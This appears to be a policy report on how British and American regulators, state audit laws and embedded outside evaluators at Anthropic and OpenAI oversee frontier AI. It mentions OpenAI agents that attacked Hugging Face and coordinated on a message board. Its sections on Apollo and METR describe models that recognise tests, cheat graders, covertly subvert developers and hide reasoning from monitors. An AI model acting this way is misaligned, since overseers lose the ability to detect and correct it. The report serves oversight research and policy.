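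Computer Weekly reported that the regulators favoured a coordinating body over a single "super-regulator", but the transcript is less definite. Breeze said that if there were such a body, Ofcom would want it to delegate matters within Ofcom's expertise. Stephenson's priority was money for the existing regulators. The ICO told the committee that AI's challenges to privacy were not "insurmountable under the current legislation", according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*. The existing regulators have an interest in keeping their roles, but they may still be right.

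In its September report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights recommended an AI bill and a new regulator, with bans on the most dangerous uses and stricter duties for riskier systems. According to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, the regulator would set codes of practice, monitor harms, take complaints and impose sanctions. The committee complained that developers can pass liability on to the companies that use their models, which are often less able to spot the risks. It also objects, in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, that regulators can't test AI systems before release or stop a release that poses unacceptable risks.

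### One model in a bank, a hospital and a chatbot

Suppose a developer sells the same model to three customers. A bank uses it to answer questions about loans, a hospital uses it to sort patients by urgency, and a social media company uses it as a chatbot. An update then makes the model answer more confidently when it lacks information. The bank misquotes some repayments, the hospital makes a few urgent patients wait, and the chatbot gives a teenager bad advice.

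The FCA would know how much harm a wrong repayment figure does, and the medicines and medical devices regulator would know which delays are dangerous. Ofcom could ask how the platform protects children, if the law it enforces covers the chatbot. Each might get a few complaints, but none would have much reason to suspect that one update had caused all three problems. The FCA and Ofcom could find the connection through the DRCF, but the medical regulator isn't a member.

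A single AI regulator would be more likely to notice the update but worse at judging how long a patient with chest pain can safely wait.

The six safety-relevant properties divide up in much the same way.

| Property of the model | What sector regulators can see | What AISI can see |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How well it does the job in their sector | Dangerous abilities, if the developer provides the model |
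| Propensities | Complaints and accidents in their sector | Behaviour in tests, which the model may recognise |
| Safeguards | Checks by the customer, such as a nurse who reviews each case | The developer's own safeguards, if it lets AISI test them |
| Security of the weights | Very little | What the developer agrees to show |
| Internal deployment | Very little | What the developer agrees to show |
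| Incident history | Incidents in their sector | What the developer or a victim reports |

No British body has both the general job of finding out about the last three and the legal power to insist on answers. The ICO is a partial exception because its authority covers personal data anywhere in the supply chain, including training. In August it said it was in regular contact with OpenAI and Anthropic and was monitoring the hacking incidents, according to ITPro's *Reports*. But if an agent steals software that contains no personal data, the ICO has no obvious reason to step in.

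Bias in the model does fall within a regulator's remit. If a hundred employers use the same model to screen job applicants, the EHRC can investigate any of them and examine the data behind a discriminatory result. But it lacks the staff to do this often, and the institute that has the staff doesn't focus on bias. Testing the model also wouldn't detect bias that comes from how people use it. Stephenson pointed out, for example, that police in London have used live facial recognition more in areas with larger ethnic minority populations.

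Parliament deliberately left another gap. If the chatbot spreads misinformation to adults without breaking the law, Ofcom can't act, and Breeze knew of no other British organisation that could.

The example therefore supports having a regulator for the models and keeping the sector regulators for their uses. On 18 November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee proposed a similar arrangement for frontier AI. The committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists what the UK lacks, including legal powers to access models, controls on internal deployment, and mandatory incident reporting. The proposed regulator could pause dangerous training or testing and block a release, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety*. Ministers would decide how much risk is acceptable, AISI would supply the technical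 evidence, and the regulator would enforce the rules.

The Bloomberg columnist would rather give AISI more power, so that a bad test result could lead directly to enforcement. This would also keep two public bodies from competing for the same few experts. But developers might be less candid with testers who could fine them, and an institute that orders changes to a model would later have to judge whether its own orders had worked. A separate regulator with the legal right to send AISI's testers into a company seems better, as long as the regulator has some technical staff of its own who can understand the problems AISI finds.

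A cheaper option for the sectors is the central body that Policy Connect's *An Ethical AI Future* proposes. It would bring the existing regulators together, make sure they have enough resources and lead the DRCF. This would help with the bank and the hospital, but the body would also need powers over developers to learn about their internal models.

### What changed in late 2026

Little of this has become law. In its November reply to the human rights committee, the government said it would keep the current arrangements under review but did not commit to an AI bill, a statutory oversight body or a legal footing for AISI, the Society for Computers & Law reported. Alex Sobel, who chairs the committee, has introduced a bill that would ban superintelligent AI and let the government monitor and restrict the technology leading up to it. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers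 Play Catch Up* predicted that the bill would make little progress without the government's support.

Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and asked developers to be transparent and work with AISI, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The November budget included another £500 million for testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. This is a single total for all of these, so AISI's share is unclear.

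The closest thing to a new legal duty is in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would require essential services such as hospitals and energy companies to report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours. In October Narayan said the government would also look at how to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI policy, said in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the plans included "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". She also warned that any reporting duty might apply only to the operators of essential services. If so, the bill would require a hospital to report a break-in by an AI agent within a day, but would not require the company running the agent to report anything.

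## United States: a small federal testing centre and private auditors under state law

Most of the leading AI developers are American, but the federal centre that tests their models gets $10 million a year and can't stop a release. Two states have passed laws on private auditors. From 2028 Illinois will require the largest developers to hire an outside auditor every year, and from 2029 California will require people who do certain AI audits to register with the state.

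Developers decide for themselves whether to release a model. The attorney general of Illinois will have to decide whether to sue a developer that breaks the state's law. To do so, the attorney general will need to know whether the company kept its safety promises, but the state now has little information beyond what companies publish.

### A federal testing centre with $10 million

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, is part of the US Department of Commerce. It tests models under voluntary agreements, so developers can decline to share a model, as they can in Britain. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years. Britain's AISI has about £66 million a year. The free model access that METR used to investigate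 the Hugging Face attack was worth 4% of CAISI's annual budget.

On 22 July, the day after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, the White House's science and technology director, Michael Kratsios, told a House committee that CAISI could use more resources. He said it was hard to recruit people who can test models because they can easily earn more in the private sector. He wants CAISI to attract talented people for "tours of duty" in government. This could bring in skills quickly, but it would create the same conflict of interest as a secondment.

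Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has sponsored a bill that would write CAISI into law and give it $20 million a year. He thinks it will need closer to $100 million. He proposed that figure in committee, then withdrew it because nobody could yet say exactly what CAISI would need. If a specialist costs $400,000 a year including overheads, $10 million pays for 25 specialists and leaves nothing for computing, while $100 million could pay for 150 and leave $40 million for computing. More funding would not let CAISI demand a model that a developer doesn't want to share.

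### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the Accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and that Trump would name someone to oversee it.

The Accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. If a company withheld an auditor's damning report, the Accord would give the government no legal right to see it. The person who oversees the Accord can ask companies for information, but they can refuse.

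### What Illinois will require

Illinois's SB 315 passed the state Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The governor signed it on 6 July 2026, and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. The audit rule applies to companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

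Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, each of these companies must publish a framework that describes how it handles catastrophic risks. The framework must cover how the company decides that a model is dangerous, protects the weights, responds to incidents and manages its internal use of models. The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied with this part of the law and assesses the company's internal controls.

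California's AB 1405 regulates the auditors themselves. The table compares the two laws, taking the California text from CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

| | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
| What it requires | A yearly audit of each large frontier developer, from 2028 | Registration of anyone who audits an AI system's controls for compliance with state law, from 2029 |
| Competence | Experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier AI safety | A team that together has the skills the audit needs |
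| Independence | Auditor and developer have no financial interest in each other; pay can't depend on the result | No interest likely to impair judgement; no auditing one's own work; nobody who had a relevant job at the company in the past 12 months |
| What the auditor may see | All materials "reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of published documents | No right of access, but the report must list any important gaps |
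| Who checks the auditor | Nobody named | A state agency, which can investigate complaints and remove auditors from the register |

*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) reports that New York's RAISE Act requires no audits, so it doesn't set standards for auditors either. DLA Piper (2026) nonetheless sees the laws of all three states as an emerging national standard for what developers must disclose. Wilson Sonsini notes that the New York act also bars private lawsuits, which leaves enforcement to the state's attorney general. CIO Dive reports that a second California measure, SB 813, sets out how outside verification organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law.

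### Auditing a company against its own promises

In May, John Curran, the Republican leader in the Illinois Senate, complained that he saw nothing in the bill to stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. Lawmakers then clarified who could do the job, and Curran became a co-sponsor.

An auditor must now have experience of hiring specialists in frontier AI safety. But the developer still picks the auditor without needing anyone's approval, and the Act sets no penalty for an auditor who does a poor job. Even the FAA, which delegated most of its checks on the 737 MAX, supervised the engineers who did them.

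The Act also lets developers write much of the standard they are audited against. Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* suggests a good test for any AI rule: whether a regulator can use it to judge a company against something other than the company's own choices. The Illinois Act only partly passes this test. Suppose one developer promises to pause any internal test within 30 minutes of a serious alarm and misses the deadline twice, while another promises only to respond appropriately. The auditor would have to report the first developer's lapses but might find nothing wrong at the second, so developers have a reason to promise less.

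Publishing the frameworks limits this a little, because anyone can read a vague one and complain about it. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must also publish a justification within 30 days. An agreed standard would limit it more. Just Security gives the example of American hiring law, where federal guidelines from 1978 specify how to compare pass rates between groups and what size of gap counts as a problem. An outsider can check an employer's aptitude test against those guidelines without accepting the employer's idea of fairness.

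TechNet, a technology industry group, objected that the bill would make private auditors decide "highly subjective" questions about safety. The Act avoids some of these questions by having auditors check whether each company follows its own framework, which makes the audit more objective but less demanding.

An audit of this kind could still have been useful at OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack, when warnings weren't reaching the leaders responsible for incidents. The Illinois auditor must check whether senior staff have the authority to carry out the framework, and could trace a few past alarms to see who in the company heard about them. But an audit in March would have been too early, because the agents didn't start their message board until May.

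### What reaches the state

The developer must publish the audit report within 30 days of receiving it and send a copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. It can redact trade secrets and details that would endanger its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Even if officials ask for the report, they are entitled only to the redacted version. The Act exempts any full report the state holds from public records requests, so lawmakers evidently expected officials to get one sometimes. But the audit rules don't require the developer to hand it over, and California's lawsuit against OpenAI suggests that getting records by legal order can be difficult.

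Illinois should learn more than most governments about how developers use their own models internally. Large developers must send the state's emergency management agency a summary of the risks from this use every three months, though they can propose another reasonable schedule. Safety staff can also report serious concerns directly to the state, and developers can't punish them for it or prevent it by contract. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that New York's act has no protection for whistleblowers.

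The agency may not be able to make sense of a quarterly risk summary, because emergency managers don't normally study AI models. But the Act requires it to charge large developers for the cost of running the scheme, so it could hire specialists without competing with schools and roads for money. CAISI, by contrast, depends on Congress for its funding.

The fines are small. A first violation costs at most $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that barely meets the $500 million threshold. Later violations can cost up to $3 million each, still far below the EU's maximum. Bad publicity from a failed audit may worry an Illinois developer more than the fine.

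### California's register

To register in California, auditors will have to pay a fee, list their certifications, describe their procedures and explain any claims they make about the accuracy of their methods. They won't have to pass an exam. The state must display a notice that registration isn't an endorsement.

The state agency relies on other people to spot bad auditors. It can investigate after someone reports a violation, and an auditor's employees are protected from retaliation if they report one. Before removing an auditor, the agency must give it time to fix the problem or contest the decision. A shallow audit may never lead to a complaint, because the company that paid for it has no reason to object and outsiders may not see enough of it to tell that it was shallow.

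Lawmakers loosened one of the independence rules before passing the law. An earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit, so an auditor could join the company the week after signing a favourable report.

Under a special provision, the law treats licensed accountants as meeting its rules on independence and competence if they follow their profession's standards. The state's accountancy board investigates complaints about them. Accountants have long experience of checking records and staying independent of clients, but the state can't tell from this whether they would notice that a developer tested its safeguards only in English.

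The best part of AB 1405 is probably the duty to report gaps in the evidence an auditor reviewed. An auditor who never saw the incident logs, for example, must say so in the report to the client, and a regulator who reads the report will know to ask for them.

The California Chamber of Commerce strongly opposed an earlier draft of the bill. Its representative, Laura Bennett, told legislators that the bill was premature because no objective standards existed for judging auditors, according to Citizen Portal. She warned that a register without them would "breed distrust". The head of the Transparency Coalition, a group that supported the bill, replied by comparing it to finance, where businesses depend on audited accounts. Bennett was right that the standards were missing, but a register could help produce them, because every auditor has to file its procedures and officials can compare them.

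Illinois requires audits but doesn't check the auditors, while California will check auditors but doesn't require frontier developers to hire one.

### Licensing private regulators

Hadfield and Clark would give private firms a much bigger job. Gillian Hadfield is an academic at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark works for Anthropic, which their plan would regulate. They first published the idea, which they call regulatory markets, in 2019. It would work roughly like this:

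1. The government decides what outcome it wants. This can be a number, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions, or a principle, such as a reasonably low rate of accidents in self-driving cars.
2. Private regulators apply for a licence and have to show that they can achieve the outcome.
3. Companies must buy regulation from a licensed regulator.
4. The private regulator writes requirements, monitors the company and penalises violations. It might, for example, build software that automatically samples a bank's transactions.
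5. The government audits the private regulators and judges them by the outcome.

Regulatory markets are meant to solve two problems. Legislatures are bad at writing technical rules, and industry bodies that write them instead don't answer to voters. Elected governments would choose the goals, and private regulators would compete to find good ways of reaching them. A private regulator could work in several countries, with a licence from each.

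This should work well for fraud, which happens often enough to count, but it works badly for catastrophes. If a licensed regulator supervises five developers for five years and none of them causes a disaster, it has a record of 25 clean company-years. By the rule used earlier for clean test runs, that record is compatible with a yearly risk of disaster as high as 11% per developer, since 1 − 0.05^(1/25) ≈ 0.11. The regulator would need about 3,000 clean company-years to show that the risk was below 1 in 1,000.

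A careful regulator and a careless one would therefore probably have identical records when their licences came up for renewal. Developers could choose the careless one because it was cheaper and asked fewer questions, and the government would have no evidence against it until something went badly wrong.

Hadfield and Clark don't think regulatory markets will work in all circumstances, and they propose them as an addition to other kinds of regulation. They also expect private regulators to invent ways of monitoring AI that the public sector is unlikely to build. If they are right, more outcomes will become measurable. But the government would then be judging the private regulators it licenses partly with tools those regulators had made, much as bank supervisors relied on the banks' own risk models.

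A government could test the private regulators directly. It might give each one a model with 20 hidden faults and count how many the regulator found, or re-inspect a few of the companies the regulators had passed. Either check would be better evidence of how well they work than another year without a disaster. The government would still need its own experts to build the test or do the inspections, even after delegating oversight.

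### When the government should do the audit itself

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) examines auditing in nine industries to work out how to divide the work between public and private auditors. It concludes that the right division depends on how dangerous the product is, how sensitive the information is, and how much it costs to verify a company's claims. For advanced AI, all three factors favour auditing by government.

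They recommend that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical tests of models, especially tests that need grey-box or white-box access. Private auditors could handle black-box tests and checks on governance and security, under public supervision. Direct public involvement makes sense for a test of whether a model can help design a biological weapon, for example, because the testers have to know what a dangerous answer looks like, and a government has good reasons not to share that knowledge with every firm that wants the contract.

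The study suggests that a large jurisdiction such as the United States may need hundreds of public employees for this work, as in nuclear safety. CAISI couldn't pay for nearly that many. The comparison is imperfect because nuclear inspectors have established standards to apply, but a lack of standards is hardly a reason to employ fewer experts. Illinois has given private auditors roughly the tasks that the study recommends for them, but without the public supervision it recommends.

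*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes relying more on private auditors, arguing that governments alone are unlikely to have enough expertise or move fast enough. It recommends a separate non-profit body to audit the auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit American listed companies. The government would approve the body's standards, and the body could take away an auditor's accreditation.

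Such a body could also address the conflict of interest that arises when developers pay their own auditors. A developer in Illinois can't make an auditor's fee depend on the result, but it can hire a different auditor the next year. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping around for a friendly auditor, and urgent research into other ways to pay auditors. The state could, for example, collect the money from developers and assign the auditors itself.

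### Four levels of assurance

Two audits can reach the same conclusion from very different amounts of evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore proposes four AI Assurance Levels, so that readers can tell how much an auditor checked.

- Level 1 corresponds to the best of current practice. The auditor mainly examines a particular system and relies heavily on information from the company. The paper recommends this as a minimum for frontier AI.
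- Level 2 requires the auditor to see more non-public information, take less on the company's word and look at risks across the whole company. The paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
- Levels 3 and 4 require the auditor to examine the full range of the company's systems and processes, with fewer and fewer assumptions. Neither is feasible yet.

An auditor has to see more at higher levels. The paper's list includes the model's internals, how the company trained it, governance records, interviews with staff, and how the company divides its computing power among projects. An auditor could use computing records to find a model that nobody mentioned, and might have found the research checkpoint that OpenAI overlooked in July this way.

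The Illinois law doesn't use these levels. Its audits sound like Level 2 because they go beyond a single system to cover internal controls, security and internal use. But an auditor could probably satisfy the law by reading policies and interviewing a few managers, without running a model or searching a log. The developer can also require the auditor to work on its premises and can restrict note-taking. The audit report must describe the audit's methods and the information the auditor reviewed, so a careful reader should be able to tell a shallow audit from a deep one, unless the developer has redacted that part.

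### Will there be enough auditors by 2028?

When Illinois lawmakers passed the bill in May, MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* estimated that the AI safety community had roughly a year and a half to build the expertise it would need, and about a year of that is left.

Illinois won't need many auditors. If ten developers meet the thresholds, about as many as received the European AI Office's safety questions, and each audit takes eight people three months, the work would total 20 person-years a year. A few firms could supply that.

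Auditors need rare skills, and CAISI, AISI, the AI Office and the developers all want to hire people who have them. Former employees of the developers know the most about how the companies work, but some may still own shares in them. The Illinois law bans a financial interest between the audit firm and the developer, but for individual members of the audit team it only requires the report to list their conflicts of interest.

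Auditors also lack an agreed method. The Illinois law requires them to follow "generally accepted auditing standards". These cover general matters such as how to gather evidence and stay independent, but not how hard to attack a model's safeguards before accepting that they work.

The research literature doesn't fill the gaps in what regulators know. For *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) screened more than 4,000 documents and found 58 on audits that examine how AI systems work together with other components or their surroundings. At most two of the 58 cited an established standard or certification. Together, the 58 documents described more than 28 approaches and 33 qualities to assess, from accuracy to trust. Most of the audits had no independent outside auditor, and over half of the documents didn't call anyone involved an "auditor".

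Davis and colleagues point out that aviation, by contrast, requires outside auditors to complete training in a recognised quality standard. They also found that nearly three-quarters of the AI audits were internal, largely because insiders could get access to the data and the model.

The 5% figure describes one kind of audit. About two-thirds of the documents only proposed a method without applying an existing one, and fewer than a third dealt with general-purpose, generative or multimodal systems. The search dates from November 2024, before Illinois required anything. The review therefore doesn't show how many working AI auditors ignore standards, but it suggests that a firm preparing for 2028 won't find a tested method in the research literature.

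Illinois will probably find enough auditors to check whether developers followed their own procedures, because accounting and cybersecurity firms already do similar work. But few of these auditors will probably be able to judge whether a developer's safety tests were any good. The state could partly make up for this by asking CAISI or AISI to review the technical parts of the first reports, if the developers agreed to show the reviewers the unredacted text.

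The emergency management agency must publish its first report on the law, with any changes it recommends, by 1 January 2029. By then it may have seen only one round of audits.

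## Anthropic and OpenAI: outside evaluators working inside the company

Illinois won't require its first audits until 2028, but in the autumn of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies. An embedded evaluator should be able to see what no test of a finished model can show, such as how the company trained the model, how staff use it, and what they did after an alarm.

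The two companies decide what to train, how far to rely on their own models, and when to stop. To judge those decisions, a public authority would need to know how much AI is speeding up the companies' research, whether their models would secretly work against them, and whether anyone would notice. By the end of November, METR's team at Anthropic had published one result, and Anthropic had removed most of the best evidence from it. OpenAI had only just signed its agreements.

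### From pledge to contract

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on slowing AI development. The first step in it was to put outside evaluators inside the laboratories. On the same day, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do this too and give the evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR report.

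What the evaluators could publish was difficult to settle. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, which carries a Reuters report, both companies had sought significant control over publication because they feared leaks of trade secrets. On 14 October METR published its proposed terms: private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that the company had recently become more open in negotiations.

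OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, points out that OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge. He welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall short of what Altman promised.

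### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators must be expert enough to know how a test can go wrong, for example when a model only pretends to share its developer's aims. They must also be independent, which rules out owning shares in the company or depending on it for money or operations. The other two requirements are deep enough access and the freedom to publish without prior restriction, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

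Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three tiers.

- In the first tier, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.
- In the second, they get more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluators can dispute in public.
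- In the third, they have similar publication rights and employee-like access. Only METR has reached this tier.

SecureBio's terms don't meet Anthropic's own requirement of freedom to publish. A company has good reason to check a report on biological weapons for dangerous details, but a right of approval also lets it block details that are merely embarrassing. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and stronger publication rights after the review.

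Anthropic is also working with Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, on model evaluations and simulated attacks. It is in early talks with Hugging Face.

### METR's six people at Anthropic

Six METR employees have Anthropic computers, office space, and internal tools roughly equal to those of the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's staff can share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, except for customer data, legally privileged material, and details of model architecture (a model's internal design).

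Without customer data, METR can't check for itself how people misuse Claude, Anthropic's model. The exclusion of legally privileged material could keep METR from seeing some of the frankest documents after an incident, if lawyers run the investigation. The exclusion of architecture may be the most serious, because a model's design affects how much of its reasoning it writes down. METR can test whether a current model's reasoning is readable, but it would have trouble warning that the next design will make reasoning harder to read.

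The six METR evaluators at Anthropic work under enforceable agreements, and the rest of METR can't see what they learn, Infobae reports. This protects Anthropic's secrets but also stops the six from asking most of their colleagues for help. METR is also due to work inside OpenAI, but its evaluators at Anthropic can't freely compare findings with those at OpenAI.

Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions about Anthropic's risks, incidents or practices. It can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories. METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content.

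### What METR did before it had this access

METR had already spent a year reviewing Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Reviewing a report is more limited than investigating a company, because the company has already chosen the question and most of the evidence. When METR reviewed a pilot report on sabotage in October 2025, much of the evidence was already in the public version. Anthropic shared an unredacted version of the next sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, and METR (2026) found the evidence generally clear.

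METR's May review was much more critical. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Part of its evidence was a survey of how its staff used the model. METR (2026) objected that the sample was too small, the questions too coarse, and the framing poor. METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

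METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but for other reasons. It had tested Opus 4.6 itself since the model's release, and nobody had publicly reported in that time that the model had automated an important field. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone. A regulator who read only the conclusion would have missed the finding that Anthropic hadn't proved its case.

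METR also criticised the argument for overlooking the danger that AI might greatly speed up AI research before it could do all of that research. Six months later, METR published an assessment of this danger.

### The first result from inside

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's central estimate that AI capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The uncertainty range is about 1.3 to 3 times.

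METR thinks most of the acceleration probably comes from AI doing AI research, and it saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further. Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so readers can't check the second conclusion.

METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is believable, since a detailed account of how Anthropic speeds up its research would be valuable to competitors. It also means that Anthropic will often have the most reason to hide the evidence an overseer most needs. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

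More disclosure would not settle every question, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and Anthropic's own researchers were also unsure what it meant. But regulators now know from METR that the bottleneck analysis exists, so they can ask Anthropic for it by name.

The result may also affect Anthropic's own rules. The company's safety policy has a threshold for a "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Mowshowitz reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR read the policy and her colleagues' report and thought Anthropic had already crossed that threshold. Her reading doesn't bind Anthropic, because the company writes and applies the policy itself. According to a list of criticisms Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the current version also drops the company's earlier commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it can't show that the risk is low.

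### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI has let outsiders test its models before release since GPT-4. In an earlier account, it described this testing as open-ended work by teams using their own methods. The new assessments extend to training and internal use, but each has a defined subject.

- Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will look for signs that models could covertly work against the company, and check whether its safeguards would notice.
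- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. (In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training rewards the attempts that score well.) It can sample checkpoints, read transcripts and monitoring records, and set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on a second assessment, of the monitors themselves.
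- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training runs.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, is the fourth assessor. OpenAI describes the first round as a whole as covering alignment and safeguards during training and internal use.

Goodfire is the least like an auditor. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish findings, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's work may make OpenAI's models safer, but a regulator shouldn't count it as independent review.

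METR's scope has a different weakness. Its first assessment covers only OpenAI's largest run, which is a sensible place to start but leaves out any problem in a smaller run, perhaps of a research model like the one behind the Hugging Face attack.

### Talking to staff, and publishing what they say

Apollo can talk to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team has to tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, Boise State Public Radio reports. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to people it hasn't already approved.

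Apollo also can't publish a claim on an employee's word alone. If an engineer says her team switched off a monitor for a weekend because of false alarms, Apollo has to establish this independently, perhaps from a gap in the monitor's records, or get OpenAI to confirm it in a formal statement called an attestation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

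This rule protects OpenAI from mistaken gossip in a published report, and Apollo's right to disclose a refusal gives the rule some force. But OpenAI may infer from a request for an attestation that someone on a small team has talked, and an engineer who expects this may keep quiet.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She also thinks only two of the four can really talk to employees. Messages can show who knew what and when, which formal records often leave out. At OpenAI, they might have shown why warnings about the agents' message board didn't reach the leaders responsible for handling incidents in time.

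### Apollo's four claims

Apollo will test four claims about OpenAI's models. Each concerns subversion, which means covertly working against the developer's intentions, and each needs different evidence.

**Training did not incentivise subversion.** If a model cheats on a task and the grader doesn't notice, training rewards both the cheating and the concealment. To look for this, Apollo needs the tasks, the grading rules, and samples of attempts that scored well. It can compare checkpoints to see when a bad habit appeared. OpenAI has promised training data, checkpoints, and records of its interventions during training. The intervention records matter because penalising a model for written thoughts about cheating could teach it to stop writing them down.

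**Strong evaluations and red teaming do not elicit subversion.** Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Apollo Research needs access to the models, enough computing power, and time to improve tests that don't work. Four months should give it much more time for this than the three days it had with GPT-6 Astra. Apollo argues that evaluators also need deeper access, including white-box access, to deal with models that recognise tests.

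The claim that models have not attempted subversion during internal use is very hard to prove, though a single confirmed attempt would disprove it. If OpenAI's models carried out 10 million internal tasks and the monitors flagged 500, Apollo could read all 500 and a random 3,000 of the rest. Even if those 3,000 were clean, by the rule of three the rate among unflagged tasks could be as high as 1 in 1,000, or about 10,000 missed attempts. Apollo could honestly report that subversion was rare, but not that it never happened.

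**Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.** Testers can instruct a model to pursue a hidden goal, then measure how often a monitor that reads its reasoning catches the model. This shows how well the monitor works on a model that is following instructions, but a model that chose to subvert its developer might write down less of its reasoning.

Much of the evidence for the second and third claims depends on the fourth. If a model can plan subversion without leaving readable traces, a clean monitoring log means little, and so does a test in which the model never mentioned being tested. Apollo will publish one report on training incentives and another on the remaining three claims, so the second report will have to explain this dependence.

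Apollo Research makes a reasonable case for using outside evaluators. Developers know their own training runs better than an outsider could, but detecting a scheming model takes other skills, which one group can develop and use at several companies. Outside evaluators can also examine secret material and report only their conclusions. Apollo accepts that this works only if such reviews become normal practice, because one cooperative developer can't support a field of expertise.

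OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and the reader's ability to judge them. METR's experience at Anthropic suggests this explanation could be an important part of the report.

### The two programmes compared

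| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| People | Six from METR with employee-like access; other evaluators with less | Six from Apollo, plus staff from METR, Goodfire and Transluce |
| Duration | No end date reported | Four months for Apollo |
| Records | Internal tools and systems, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records, depending on the assessment; no Slack |
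| Staff contact | Staff can talk to METR as they would to a colleague, outside the excluded categories | Apollo can talk to pre-approved staff, and has to involve OpenAI before substantive talks with others |
| Publication | METR needs no approval; it can publicly dispute redactions | Apollo can publish unfavourable findings and explain the effect of redactions; staff remarks need proof or an attestation |
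| Who pays | METR accepts no payment | METR accepts no payment; terms for the other three not reported |
| Who can end it | No law requires Anthropic to continue | No law requires OpenAI to continue or renew |

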